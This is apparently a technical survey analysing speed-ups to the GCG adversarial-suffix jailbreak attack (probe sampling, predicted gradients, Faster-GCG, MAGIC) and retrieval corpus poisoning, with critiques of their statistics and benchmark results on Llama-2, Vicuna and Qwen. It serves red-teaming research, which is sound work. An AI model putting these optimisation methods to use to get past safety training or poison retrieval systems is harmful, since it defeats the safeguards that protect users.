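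| 0.3 | 0.91σ | 2.37σ | 2.75σ |
| 0.5 | 1.52σ | 2.68σ | 2.92σ |
| 0.8 | 2.43σ | 2.99σ | 3.04σ |

Even a weak proxy is useful if enough of its choices are actually tested. With a correlation of 0.3, testing 16 candidates chosen by the proxy gives a slightly better result than testing 64 chosen at random. Relying on a single choice works poorly unless the correlation is very high. These distances are measured from the average candidate, so they overstate the benefit of screening late in a search, just as the 77% overstated how well small batches perform.

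Like AutoPrompt, the method in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) retests the 50 tokens the gradient ranks highest at each position, because the gradient's approximation of the loss may be loose. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses the same reasoning to justify replacing GCG's gradient with a predicted one. The prediction need not be exact, since GCG still chooses the final token by its true loss. This tolerance depends on how many candidates the attack tests, so an attack that uses a rougher ranking and also tests fewer candidates gives up the protection that made the rougher ranking acceptable.

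Probe sampling retests more candidates when the draft model is a weaker proxy for the target, as it should. It tests a random sample of candidates on both models and converts the rank correlation ρ between their results into an agreement score α between 0 and 1. It then retests (1 − α) × B/R candidates, where R is a fixed setting. By the paper's formula, α equals (1 + ρ)/2, so a draft model that ranks candidates at random scores 0.5, and only one that ranks them in reverse scores 0. With B = 512 and R = 8, the method retests 32 candidates when the draft model is uninformative, and 64 only when its ranking is reversed. The random sample gives some protection, because its candidates have also been tested on the target model and can still be chosen.

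### Where the normal model breaks down

Candidates are not independent. Each keeps 19 of the current 20 tokens, and those that change the same position all remove the same token. If that token was important, nearly every replacement will be bad. A batch of 512 contains about 26 swaps per position, which provide less information than 26 independent draws would. A batch of 64 contains about three per position and misses a given position only 4% of the time. To the extent that the position determines the result, small batches lose less than the normal model predicts.

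Testing fewer candidates loses more if a few swaps are far better than the rest, as the concentration of large gains found by Cardoso and colleagues suggests, because a small random batch is likely to miss them. If gains followed an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, the best of 512 would lie 5.8σ from the average and the best of 64 only 3.7σ, so an eighth of the tests would keep 64% of the distance instead of 77%. Since the swaps with large gains tend to have good gradient ranks, an attack that tests fewer candidates may do better to take them from the top of the shortlist than to draw evenly from all of it. The tail must become thin again near the end of a successful search, because the loss can't fall below zero.

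Choosing the best change at each step, known as greedy choice, also does not always give the best final result. The benefits of a set of changes are submodular if each change adds less the more changes are already in place. If, in addition, no change ever does harm, greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) applied this theory to attacks on text. The theory is not guaranteed to apply to an adversarial suffix, where a swap can do harm and two tokens may work only as a pair. The 2018 method uses the gradient to choose several words, then tests combinations of replacements to capture their joint effect.

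Experiments confirm that greedy search can reach a poor final result. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that beam search fooled their news classifier more often than greedy search did, especially when they required the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly on 50 features, chosen to include many hard ones, using identical starting prompts so that only the random draws differed between runs. The gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the highest activation that the feature reached on ordinary text. If random draws matter that much, choosing each step from 512 candidates instead of 64 may improve the final suffix less than it improves the step, and some of the compute might be better used on a second run.

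## Experiments that vary one part of the search

If the normal model is roughly right, an attack can rank its candidates with a crude filter and lose little, provided it still tests enough of them exactly. Checking this requires experiments that change one component of GCG and keep the rest. The most detailed are on probe sampling, which replaces most of the exact tests, and gradient prediction, which replaces the gradient.

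### One step of probe sampling

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues introduced probe sampling in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. Their main draft model is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama-2-7B.

1. The attack computes the gradient and draws 512 candidates, exactly as in GCG.
2. GPT-2 computes the loss of all 512. Meanwhile the target model computes the loss of 32 of them, picked at random. These 32 are the probe set.
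3. The program ranks the probe set by each model's losses and turns the rank correlation into an agreement score α.
4. It keeps the (1 − α) × B/R candidates to which GPT-2 gives the lowest loss, with R = 8. The better the two models agree, the fewer it keeps.
5. The target model tests the candidates that remain. The best of these and the probe set becomes the new suffix.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target, α averaged 0.45, so the filter kept about 0.55 × 64 = 35 candidates. The probe set adds 32, for a total of about 67 tests on the target instead of 512, a 7.6-fold reduction.

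The program measures the two models' agreement again at every step because that agreement may change when the suffix does. All candidates in a batch differ from the same suffix by one token, so Zhao and colleagues expect models that agree on 32 of them to agree on the rest.

### What the filter saves

On single harmful requests against Llama-2, the FLOPs per step fell by a factor of 5.0, from 202.3 trillion to 40.7 trillion. The time fell by a factor of 3.5, from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds.

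The GPT-2 passes and the gradient computation explain part of the shortfall from 7.6. GPT-2's 512 passes take about as many FLOPs as 9 passes through the target model, and the gradient takes about as many as 3 passes. A step therefore takes the equivalent of about 79 target passes instead of 515, which would be a 6.5-fold saving. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, but GPT-2 may split garbled suffixes into more tokens than Llama-2 does, which would raise its share of the FLOPs.

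Running time falls less than FLOPs because a small model doesn't use a large GPU efficiently. When Zhao and colleagues cut the probe set from 32 candidates to 16, they saved only 0.03 seconds per step, because GPT-2 was still processing the batch after the target model had finished.

At its measured speed of 18 milliseconds per candidate, plain GCG could test about 140 random candidates in 2.6 seconds. For deciding whether to use a draft model at all, the natural comparison is therefore between probe sampling and GCG with B = 140, not B = 512. By the best-of-B calculation, a filter with a correlation of 0.45 would do slightly better than 140 random tests, and an uninformative filter would do clearly worse.

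The reduction was smaller on Vicuna-7B, where probe sampling cut the time per step from 4.8 to 2.3 seconds and halved the FLOPs. A probe-sampling step took about as long as on Llama-2, but a GCG step took only half as long. The reason for GCG's shorter steps is unclear, since both methods succeeded on nearly every request and early endings should therefore have lowered both averages.

### A higher success rate than full testing

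Surprisingly, the attack seemed to get stronger with probe sampling. Zhao and colleagues ran 500 steps on each of 100 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and judged success by refusal matching. On Llama-2, the ASR rose from 69% with GCG to 81% with probe sampling. It rose from 57% to 69% for exact strings, and from 84% to 93% for suffixes optimised on several requests and tried on new ones. On Vicuna, the ASR for single requests was already 99% with GCG and reached 100% with probe sampling.

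With 100 requests per method, the difference between 69% and 81% has a standard error of about 6 points, so its statistical significance is borderline on its own. The other Llama-2 results differ in the same direction, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter helps by adding randomness. GCG always takes the best of its 512 candidates, but an imperfect filter sometimes makes it take another one, which might keep it out of dead ends. They compare this with training a neural network on small random batches of data, where noise can help. They also tested different values of R, which sets how many candidates survive the filter. The ASR was 60% at R = 64, 85% at R = 8 and 79% at R = 1, which they take as a sign that both too much and too little randomness do harm.

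One of the paper's experiments contradicts this explanation. It varied the size of the probe set, which in the largest setting contained all 512 candidates. The attack then tests every candidate on the target model and takes the best, as plain GCG does, so the filter has no influence on the choice. The ASR was 87%, compared with 66% for GCG on the same 100 validation requests. Pruning can't explain this 21-point gap because neither procedure prunes any candidates.

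The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so it probably isn't luck either. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the software, the number format or the rule for filtering out unusable tokens. That difference may also account for some or all of the rise from 69% to 81% in the main result.

Other results from the same study count against randomness as the cause. Simulated annealing, which adds a different kind of randomness, hardly changed GCG's ASR, and adding it to probe sampling lowered ASR from 81% to 74%. Zhao and colleagues also added their filter to AutoPrompt, APE (which looks for useful task instructions) and AutoDAN (which evolves readable attack prompts). Across seven tests of these methods, the searches ran 1.8 to 3.0 times faster, and accuracy or ASR changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 points. If noise from the filter generally improved greedy searches,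 some of these should have improved more.

### How many exact tests the attack needs

The safest comparison is between settings of the same program. Zhao and colleagues varied R, the probe set size, and the agreement score α (which they fixed at four values instead of measuring). Each change alters the number of candidates that the target model tests. The table orders the settings by that number, calculated with α = 0.45 where the program measured α and ignoring the few candidates that fall in both groups.

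| Setting (default: R = 8, probe set of 32, measured α) | Random tests | Tests chosen by GPT-2 | Total | ASR | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 64 | 32 | 4 | 36 | 60% | 2.01 |
| α fixed at 0.9 | 32 | 6 | 38 | 70% | 2.17 |
| Probe set of 8 | 8 | 35 | 43 | 64% | 2.10 |
| R = 16 | 32 | 18 | 50 | 70% | 2.31 |
| Probe set of 16 | 16 | 35 | 51 | 72% | 2.57 |
| α fixed at 0.6 | 32 | 26 | 58 | 77% | 2.41 |
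| Default | 32 | 35 | 67 | 85% | 2.60 |
| α fixed at 0.3 | 32 | 45 | 77 | 75% | 2.71 |
| α fixed at 0 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 81% | 3.01 |
| R = 4 | 32 | 70 | 102 | 81% | 3.02 |
| Probe set of 128 | 128 | 35 | 163 | 86% | 3.41 |
| R = 2 | 32 | 141 | 173 | 76% | 3.41 |
| Probe set of 256 | 256 | 35 | 291 | 85% | 5.61 |
| R = 1 | 32 | 282 | 314 | 79% | 5.19 |
| Probe set of 512 | 512 | none needed | 512 | 87% | 9.58 |

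The ASR has no clear trend from 67 tests upwards. The nine settings in that range average 82%, and their results vary about as much as chance would produce with 100 requests. The six settings below 67 tests average 69%.

Within this program, cutting the tests from 512 to 67 lowered the ASR from 87% to 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 8. This is good evidence that the attack can skip most of its exact tests without becoming much weaker over 500 steps, but not that skipping them makes it stronger.

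The success rate drops more steeply just below 67 tests than theory would suggest. Cutting the tests by a quarter, from 67 to 50, lowers it by 15 points, while cutting them by seven eighths, from 512 to 67, lowers it by only 2. A lucky default run may partly explain this. Zhao and colleagues chose R = 8 and the probe set of 32 because they did well on these 100 requests, and they compare every ablation with the same 85%. If that run was a few points above its true average, every alternative looks worse relative to the default than it is.

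Two of their runs happen to show how much results vary by chance. They tried four formulas for the agreement score, including Kendall's tau and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. These two are equal when no two candidates have exactly the same loss, so both runs should have kept nearly the same number of candidates throughout. The ASR was 74% with one and 79% with the other, so a 5-point difference between single runs is very weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

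Zhao and colleagues argue instead that the ASR is low with small probe sets because 8 or 16 candidates are too few to measure agreement accurately, so the filter keeps the wrong number. That may contribute, but the total number of tests explains the results equally well. Removing 16 random tests lowered the ASR to 72%, and removing 17 or 18 tests chosen by GPT-2 lowered it to 70%. If GPT-2's choices were much better than random ones, removing them should have lowered the ASR more.

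It is therefore unclear whether GPT-2 contributes anything. A control could test 67 of the 512 candidates, chosen at random, and compare the result with the default setting, but Zhao and colleagues don't include one.

### What an agreement score of 0.45 means

The score itself should say how good a filter GPT-2 is, but its definition is ambiguous. Spearman's rank correlation, with d for the difference between a candidate's two ranks and k here for the size of the probe set, is

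ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

The paper's formula for α has a 3 where Spearman's has a 6, which makes α = (1 + ρ)/2, but the code in its appendix uses the ordinary ρ. An α of 0.45 is therefore a moderate correlation of 0.45 if it was computed with the code, or a correlation of −0.10 if it was computed with the formula, which would make GPT-2 no better than chance.

The timings confirm that the number of candidates tested is about the same either way. Steps took 2.41 seconds with α fixed at 0.6 and 2.71 seconds with α fixed at 0.3. With the measured score they took 2.60 seconds, as expected for a filter that keeps about 38 candidates.

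The evidence is mixed on whether the reported scores come from the code's version of the correlation or the printed formula. A rank correlation of 0.45 over 32 random candidates has a sampling error of about 0.15, so the score should vary by at least that much from step to step, even if the true agreement never changed. Zhao and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.11, which is too small for the code's version but fits the printed formula, which halves the sampling error to 0.09. But the printed formula gives an odd result for Sheared-LLaMA, a smaller model made by pruning Llama-2. Its score of 0.35 would mean a correlation of −0.30, so it would tend to rank candidates in the opposite order to Llama-2. The appendix code doesn't show which version was used because it is a simplified listing that would not run as printed.

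Whichever version is correct, most of the variation in α could be sampling error. Zhao and colleagues take it as proof that agreement really differs between batches and that the filter should adapt. The measured score did better than all four fixed values (85%, against 70% to 81%), but this comparison again relies on the default run.

The study's conclusion about candidate testing depends on which version is correct. If the true correlation is 0.45, the results support the idea that a low-compute filter can find most of the good candidates. If it is −0.10, the filter is random, and the results suggest that an attack with 67 random candidates per step does about as well as one with 512.

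### Draft models, agreement and transfer

If agreement made the filter work, draft models with higher scores should give stronger attacks. Among the seven that Zhao and colleagues tried, the opposite happened. Flan-T5 had the highest score, 0.61, and the lowest ASR, 57%. Sheared-LLaMA had the lowest score, 0.35, and the highest ASR, 91%. Across all seven the correlation between score and ASR is −0.86. (The paper remarks that even the weaker draft models beat GCG's 66%, which isn't true of Flan-T5.)

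The method itself produces part of this pattern, because it retests fewer candidates when the score is higher. By its formula, it retested about 25 candidates per step with Flan-T5 and 42 with Sheared-LLaMA. On the normal model, though, Flan-T5's better ranking should have made up for retesting fewer.

A more likely reason is that α compares rankings over 32 random candidates, most of them mediocre, while the attack depends on the few best. A draft model could order the mediocre ones correctly and still miss the best. Because the attack uses the same draft model for all 500 steps, that model would miss the same kinds of token every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute Sheared-LLaMA's success to its descent from Llama-2, which fits the ASRs but doesn't explain why its α was so low. Measuring how often the target model's best candidate survives the filter would be more informative than a rank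 correlation, and the program could do this by occasionally testing a full batch.

Model size did not predict the results either. Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 82% and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion, reached 72%, while GPT-2 reached 85% with a tenth of the parameters. Models with more than a billion parameters also needed a second GPU, and a step with Sheared-LLaMA took 3.93 seconds.

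Heavy pruning lowers transfer too. Zhao and colleagues took suffixes optimised on Llama-2 and tried them on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B:

| Attack on Llama-2 | ASR on Llama-2 | ASR on Vicuna-7B | ASR on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-2, R = 1 | 79% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-2, R = 8 | 85% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-2, R = 64 | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Flan-T5 | 57% | 78% | 69% |

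Suffixes from the settings that failed more often on Llama-2 also failed more often elsewhere. Moderate pruning made little difference. The GCG row may not be directly comparable with the others, because its 69% matches the result on the test requests, while the other rows match results on the validation requests, where GCG scored 66%.

### Replacing the gradient instead of the tests

Probe sampling reduces the computation spent on testing candidates but computes the gradient as usual. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, by Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, keeps GCG's testing step unchanged and replaces the backward pass that computes the gradient. Its attack runs the model forward, takes the internal vectors at layer 18 and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to estimate the gradient at each suffix position. It then uses this estimate to shortlist candidates, which it tests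 on the target model.

To obtain the matrix, they ran ordinary GCG for 25 steps on 80 HarmBench requests and saved the suffix at every stage. They added seven copies of each saved suffix, each with one token changed at random, which made 16,640 examples. They then fitted a linear regression from the internal vectors to the true gradients. The regression predicts only the direction of the gradient at each position, which is enough to rank the tokens there.

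The attack lost no measurable strength. The table gives the ASR on 320 other HarmBench requests, scored by HarmBench's own judge, and on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a similar collection, scored by a language model.

| Target model | HarmBench, exact gradient | HarmBench, predicted gradient | JailbreakBench, exact gradient | JailbreakBench, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
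| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 21% | 21% |

The measured difference on Qwen2.5-3B with HarmBench is 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way, so a loss of 6 points remains possible.

In the same study, predicted gradients did badly when no exact testing followed. Ciosek and colleagues also attacked the embeddings directly, changing them slightly in the direction of the gradient. After ten such changes, the ASR on Qwen2.5-3B was 72.1% with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. The two kinds of attack used different predictors, but the contrast between their results supports the reasoning behind GCG that gradient errors accumulate when an attack follows the gradient without testing, and that exact testing catches most of them.

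#### A speed-up that FLOPs cannot explain

Predicted gradients let GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. Counted in FLOPs, a speed-up this large should be impossible at standard settings. A step with 512 candidates takes 1,030 units, and the backward pass accounts for only 4 of them, so removing it saves 0.4%. By the formula, a 1.5-fold speed-up requires B = 3, and a threefold speed-up requires B = 0, which means testing no candidates.

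The paper's appendix specifies 25 steps, a shortlist of 64 tokens per position and a ten-token suffix, but for B it refers only to the default of "the GCG implementation". The published speeds help narrow down the value of B. On Qwen2.5-3B, dividing successful attacks per second by the ASR gives about 0.16 requests per second with exact gradients and 0.35 with predicted ones. At 25 steps per request, each step took about 0.25 seconds with exact gradients and 0.115 with predicted ones, so leaving out the backward pass saved about 0.13 seconds per step.

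The simplest embedding attack offers a check on this result because it computes one gradient and little else. On the same model, it took 0.16 seconds per request with an exact gradient and 0.014 seconds with a predicted one. This saves about 0.14 seconds, as in GCG, so the speed-up in GCG is real and comes from predicting the gradient.

That leaves about 0.1 seconds per step for testing candidates, which isn't enough for 512. If the program cached the request and ran only the suffix and the target string for each candidate, about 13 tokens, then 512 candidates would take 0.13 seconds on an A100 at its theoretical peak, at two operations per parameter. Programs usually reach about half that speed. At half the peak speed, 0.1 seconds is enough for up to 200 candidates with a cache, or about 30 if the program reran the whole prompt for each one. Unless many runs stopped early, B was therefore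 well below 512.

A small B explains only part of the result, since 30 candidates are still ten times as many as the FLOP formula allows. Computing the gradient also takes far longer than its FLOP count implies. For a single short prompt, a forward and backward pass through a 3-billion-parameter model would take about 5 milliseconds at the GPU's peak speed, but here it took 160. Most of the GPU sits idle when it processes one short sequence instead of a batch of candidates. Attacking up to 16 requests at once would have hidden this overhead in the timing runs by Wang and colleagues.

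A predicted gradient would shorten a standard attack by only about 1%. On Llama-2-7B, it saved about 0.1 seconds in the embedding attacks, while a GCG step with 512 candidates takes 9.2 seconds. Training the matrix also takes time. If each of the 16,640 training gradients took 0.16 seconds, computing them one at a time would take 44 minutes. The matrix shortens an attack on Qwen2.5-3B by about 3.3 seconds, so it would take about 800 attacks to recover that time. Ciosek and colleagues expect to need a new matrix for each model and each kind of request.

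A rough gradient is also more easily good enough in short runs with few candidates, because many changes are improvements early in a search and the shortlist needn't be very good. Each attack used at most about 5,000 candidates, compared with 256,000 in standard GCG. On Llama-2, ten random tokens with no search succeeded on 8.1% of the HarmBench requests, almost half the rate of the full attack.

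### Varying the batch or the shortlist alone

The most direct way to test the effect of the number of candidates is to change only that number in GCG. Wang and colleagues did this by cutting B from 64 to 16. ASR fell from 62% to 50%, a difference of only 6 successes among 50 requests, or about 1.2 standard errors. This result agrees with the decline below 67 tests in the probe-sampling results, but wouldn't establish a decline by itself.

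*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports the same kind of experiment outside language models. Its authors adapted GCG to fool Magika, the model that identifies file types in Gmail's malware detection pipeline, and varied the number of changes the attack tries per step. Trying more changes helped, but with diminishing returns past a certain point. The authors attribute this to how well the gradient finds the important changes. A file classifier may have a much smoother or simpler loss than a language model, so returns may diminish at a different point for language models.

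The matching test for the gradient would be to draw candidates at random from the whole vocabulary instead of from the 256 best-ranked tokens per position, then test them and keep the best as usual. Some published baselines use random tokens but change more than one part of the search. Ciosek and colleagues tried random suffixes, which they note involve no search. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which compares models of different sizes, runs GCG with B = 128 and a shortlist of 256, next to a baseline called RandomToken. RandomToken replaces all ten suffix tokens at every step and stops if the model gives a wrong answer. It never compares losses or builds on an earlier suffix, so its results can't separate the value of the gradient from the value of exact testing.

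Cardoso and colleagues came closer when they drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, but they did this at saved points of earlier searches and did not run whole searches with random shortlists. Their results also have some bearing on k, the length of the shortlist. Since a token's rank did little to predict whether it would help, moderate changes to k should have little effect on how often a candidate helps, though a larger k may make large improvements rarer.

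Ciosek and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on gradient quality. They mixed exact and predicted gradients in seven proportions and held every other setting fixed, but they used a one-step embedding attack rather than GCG. On Llama-2 with JailbreakBench, the ASR was 0% with the purely predicted gradient and 6% (three of 50 requests) both with one tenth of the exact gradient mixed in and with the exact gradient alone.

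### What samples of this size can show

These experiments can detect large losses. The drop from 85% to 60% at R = 64 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiments can't show whether an attack with 67 tests has an ASR 5 points lower than one with 512, or whether one draft model is slightly better than another. Detecting a 5-point difference around an ASR of 80% takes about 1,000 attacks per setting if the two sets of runs are independent. At 77 minutes per attack, the setting with 512 candidates alone would occupy an A100 for about 1,300 hours.

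Repeating runs is as important as adding requests, because GCG runs that start from the same prompt can end with very different results. The starting point also matters. In experiments by Cardoso and colleagues, text generated by the model was a better start than random tokens in 62% of cases. With only one run per request, these influences can't be separated from the effect of the setting being tested.

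All probe-sampling settings ran for 500 steps, regardless of how long each step took. The results therefore measure what an attack loses per step, but not how probe sampling ranks when every method gets the same compute.

Final loss would be a better measure than attack success rate (ASR) for detecting small differences between attacks. Two attacks that both succeed, or both fail, add nothing to a comparison of success rates, but their final losses usually differ. If researchers started both attacks from the same suffix on the same request and compared the final losses, they could detect these differences with far fewer runs.

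## New ways of choosing candidates, as tested by their authors

An attack's running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Probe sampling reduces the time per step. Most other published improvements to GCG keep the time per step the same but change how the attack chooses its candidates, so that it needs fewer steps or loses less effectiveness with a small batch. Their authors all report gains over GCG, but the size of a gain depends partly on how they ran GCG for the comparison.

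### Ranking tokens by direction and distance

GCG ranks replacement tokens by a dot product, which grows with the length of the move from the current token to the new one. A distant token can therefore rank first even if the move is poorly aligned with the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token lies at the origin, and moving to (x, y) changes the loss by −x + 0.1(x² + y²). The gradient at the origin reflects only the −x term, so GCG estimates that the loss will fall by x.

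| Token | Location | Reduction GCG expects | Length of move | Cosine | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | (2, 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| C | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The cosine measures how closely a move follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest. It is 1 for a move in exactly that direction and 0 for a move at right angles to it. GCG ranks A above B, although B lowers the loss three times as much.

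Faster-GCG subtracts from each candidate's score a penalty proportional to the length of the move. With a penalty weight of 0.5, A scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and B scores 2 − 1.03 = 0.97, so B comes first. With a weight of 0.2, A stays first, by 2.0 to 1.59. The choice of weight can therefore change the ranking. Li and colleagues use a weight of 10 for all their models.

TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, filters candidates by direction before taking step size into account. It keeps the k tokens with the highest cosine at each position, then draws from these with a probability that rises with the expected reduction. In the example, if k is 2, the filter keeps B and C, and B gets 98% of the draws at the paper's temperature setting. If k is 3, A also passes the filter and gets 88% of the draws, because the second stage again favours long moves. The method works only if the filter is strict enough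 to remove tokens like A. In the paper's experiments, the filter keeps 256 of about 32,000 tokens at each position.

### What Faster-GCG gains with a small batch

Faster-GCG also draws tokens near the top of its shortlist more often, whereas standard GCG draws evenly from the whole shortlist. A token with rank r on a shortlist of k tokens is drawn with a probability proportional to (k + 1 − r)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. With the paper's settings of k = 32 and τ = 0.1, the top token at a position gets 29% of the draws and the top five get 84%. The program also records every suffix it tests so that it never tests one twice. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the suffixes GCG tests are repeats.

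A 2026 revision of the paper reports tests of the method on five open models with up to eight billion parameters. Every attack in the GCG family used a 20-token suffix, 64 candidates per step and 500 steps. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the reported ASR is the average grade, not strictly the share of attacks that succeeded. An attack's score on each request was the best grade among its ten lowest-loss suffixes. This raises the scores, but GCG was scored the same way.

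On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the ASR averaged 69.5% for Faster-GCG and 65.8% for GCG. Faster-GCG also reached a lower loss on all five models. The paper's more prominent figure of 78.1% is for Faster-GCG++, a variant that uses 40 tokens and puts them before the request. Li and colleagues present it as an exploration of the method's limits. GCG was tested without the extra tokens or the new placement, so the difference between 78.1% and 65.8% is weak evidence about the effect of candidate choice.

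They base their claim of an eightfold saving on Llama-2-7B, where they also ran the attacks with 512 candidates:

| Attack | B | Average loss | ASR | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 minutes |
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 minutes |
| Probe sampling | 512 | 0.421 | 56.8% | 12 minutes |

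With 64 candidates, Faster-GCG matches the ASR of GCG with 512, although its loss is slightly higher. All of the time saving comes from the smaller batch, and GCG saves the same amount of time when its batch is cut to 64. But that cut raises GCG's loss and lowers its ASR by 7 points. Faster-GCG avoids about 80% of the rise in loss and all of the drop in ASR. With 512 candidates, the two methods barely differ, as one would expect if large batches make up for poor ranking.

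The table has no row for GCG with 64 candidates and more than 500 steps. Such a run could complete up to 3,500 steps in the 49 minutes that the large batch takes, and it would show whether plain GCG can also recover the loss. Plain GCG with 64 candidates reached a lower loss in less time than probe sampling with 512, which contradicts the gains Zhao and colleagues reported for it.

Li and colleagues then removed the three changes one at a time. Without the distance penalty, the loss rose from 0.268 to 0.347, almost as high as GCG's. Without the preference for top-ranked tokens, it rose to 0.309. Without the record of tested suffixes, it rose to 0.563 and the ASR fell to 42.2%, far worse than GCG.

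That last result is too large to come from skipping 6% of the tests. More likely, the record helps by stopping the search from returning to suffixes it has already left. Faster-GCG, like GCG, moves to the best candidate even if it is worse than the current suffix. When the draws concentrate on a few tokens per position, the next step's candidates will often include the suffix the search has just left, and the search goes back to it. The record forces the search to move to a new suffix instead.

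The effect of the distance penalty is harder to determine. In the published pseudo-code, the plain gradient selects the shortlist and the penalty only reorders the tokens on it. If the program then draws from the shortlist with equal probability, the penalty has no effect. Yet the version that draws this way reached a lower loss than GCG, 0.309 compared with 0.350. Either the program applies the penalty when it selects the shortlist, contrary to the pseudo-code, or the improvement comes entirely from the record of tested suffixes.

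### Random or fixed candidates

The temperature τ in Faster-GCG controls how randomly the attack chooses tokens. At τ = 0, it always takes the top-ranked tokens at each position, and at infinite τ it draws evenly. On Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.292 and an ASR of 64.2% with deterministic choice, 0.268 and 66.0% at τ = 0.1, and 0.309 and 63.9% with even draws. Differences of 2 points on 100 requests could easily be due to chance, and the losses differ only moderately. How the attack draws from a short list of tokens seems to matter less than which tokens are on the list.

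*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* reports a larger benefit from deterministic choice in attacks on retrieval systems. These systems turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages closest to the query. The attack optimises a 30-token passage to appear among the top 20 results for as many queries as possible. Approximate greedy gradient descent tests the five top-ranked tokens at each of the 30 positions, 150 candidates in all. The comparison method, a version of HotFlip, picks one position at random and tests the 150 top-ranked tokens there. Both methods ran for 2,000 steps and kept the current passage if no candidate was better.

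Against the ANCE retriever, the new method succeeded on 80.9% of the queries in one collection, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. In another collection, it succeeded on 93.6%, compared with 76.2% for HotFlip. Against four other retrievers, its gains were mostly between 0 and 5 percentage points, often smaller than the variation between the four runs of each method. In one case, HotFlip did slightly better.

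But the two methods differ in where they test candidates as well as in randomness. The paper's method tests candidates at every position, much as GCG does, while HotFlip tests them at a single position, much as AutoPrompt does. The paper reports that its candidate set contained the best available change over 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13% of the time. HotFlip's set covers only one position in 30, so it would usually miss the best change even if its ranking were perfect. A fair test of determinism would compare the five top-ranked tokens per position with five random draws per position from a longer shortlist.

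The gradient may also be more reliable for retrievers than for language models. In the same study, it picked the best token 9% of the time and one of the ten best 58%. On a language model, Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between the gradient's ranking of the shortlist and the true ranking, so relying on the top of the gradient's ranking offers less benefit there.

### Choosing where to change the suffix

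GCG picks positions at random, so it tests replacements for tokens that already work well as often as for tokens that hinder the attack. MAGIC, from the index-gradient study by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Faster-GCG), uses the gradient to choose positions as well as tokens. A position is eligible for change if the gradient value of its current token is positive, which means that giving that token a little more weight would raise the loss. MAGIC keeps tokens whose values are negative.

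The rule came from observing that, over 1,000 steps of ordinary GCG, the winning candidate usually replaced a token whose value was positive. This makes sense because the estimated effect of a swap is the new token's value minus the old one's. But zero is an arbitrary threshold. Suppose one position has a current value of 0.5 and a best replacement at −1.0, while another has a current value of −0.2 and a best replacement at −2.0. The estimated reductions are 1.5 and 1.8, but MAGIC would change only the first position, where the reduction is smaller.

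MAGIC also changes several tokens in each candidate. If j positions are eligible, it replaces the tokens at √j of them, chosen at random, so with nine eligible positions it changes three tokens. It still tests 512 candidates per step.

On 50 AdvBench requests, with Llama-2-7B as the target and a limit of 1,000 steps, the ASR (confirmed by human readers) was 54% for GCG and 74% for MAGIC. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for MAGIC, but its tables give 74%.) A step took 8.9 seconds with either method, so MAGIC's 1.5-fold speed-up comes entirely from taking fewer steps, an average of 334 instead of 510.

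Those averages seem to cover only the attacks that succeeded. In the same table, GCG with a better starting suffix has an ASR of 68% and an average of 64 steps. If each failure had counted as 1,000 steps, the average would have been at least 320. An attacker doesn't know in advance which attacks will fail, so the failures should count too. If each failed attack ran to the limit, GCG took about 735 steps per request and MAGIC about 507, again a ratio of about 1.5. Per successful attack, the figures are about 1,360 and 685, or half as many for MAGIC. With 50 requests, a rise in ASR from 54% to 74% is about two standard errors, so a real improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

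The benefit of MAGIC varied when it was combined with other methods. Adding it to probe sampling left the ASR at 60% and reduced the average number of steps only from 429 to 389. Adding it to MC-GCG, a method described below, reduced the average from 55 steps to 23, with an ASR of 100% either way. MAGIC also improved transfer. Its suffixes optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 54% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5, compared with 10% for GCG. MAGIC's rate was 35% when the search used Vicuna and Guanaco together.

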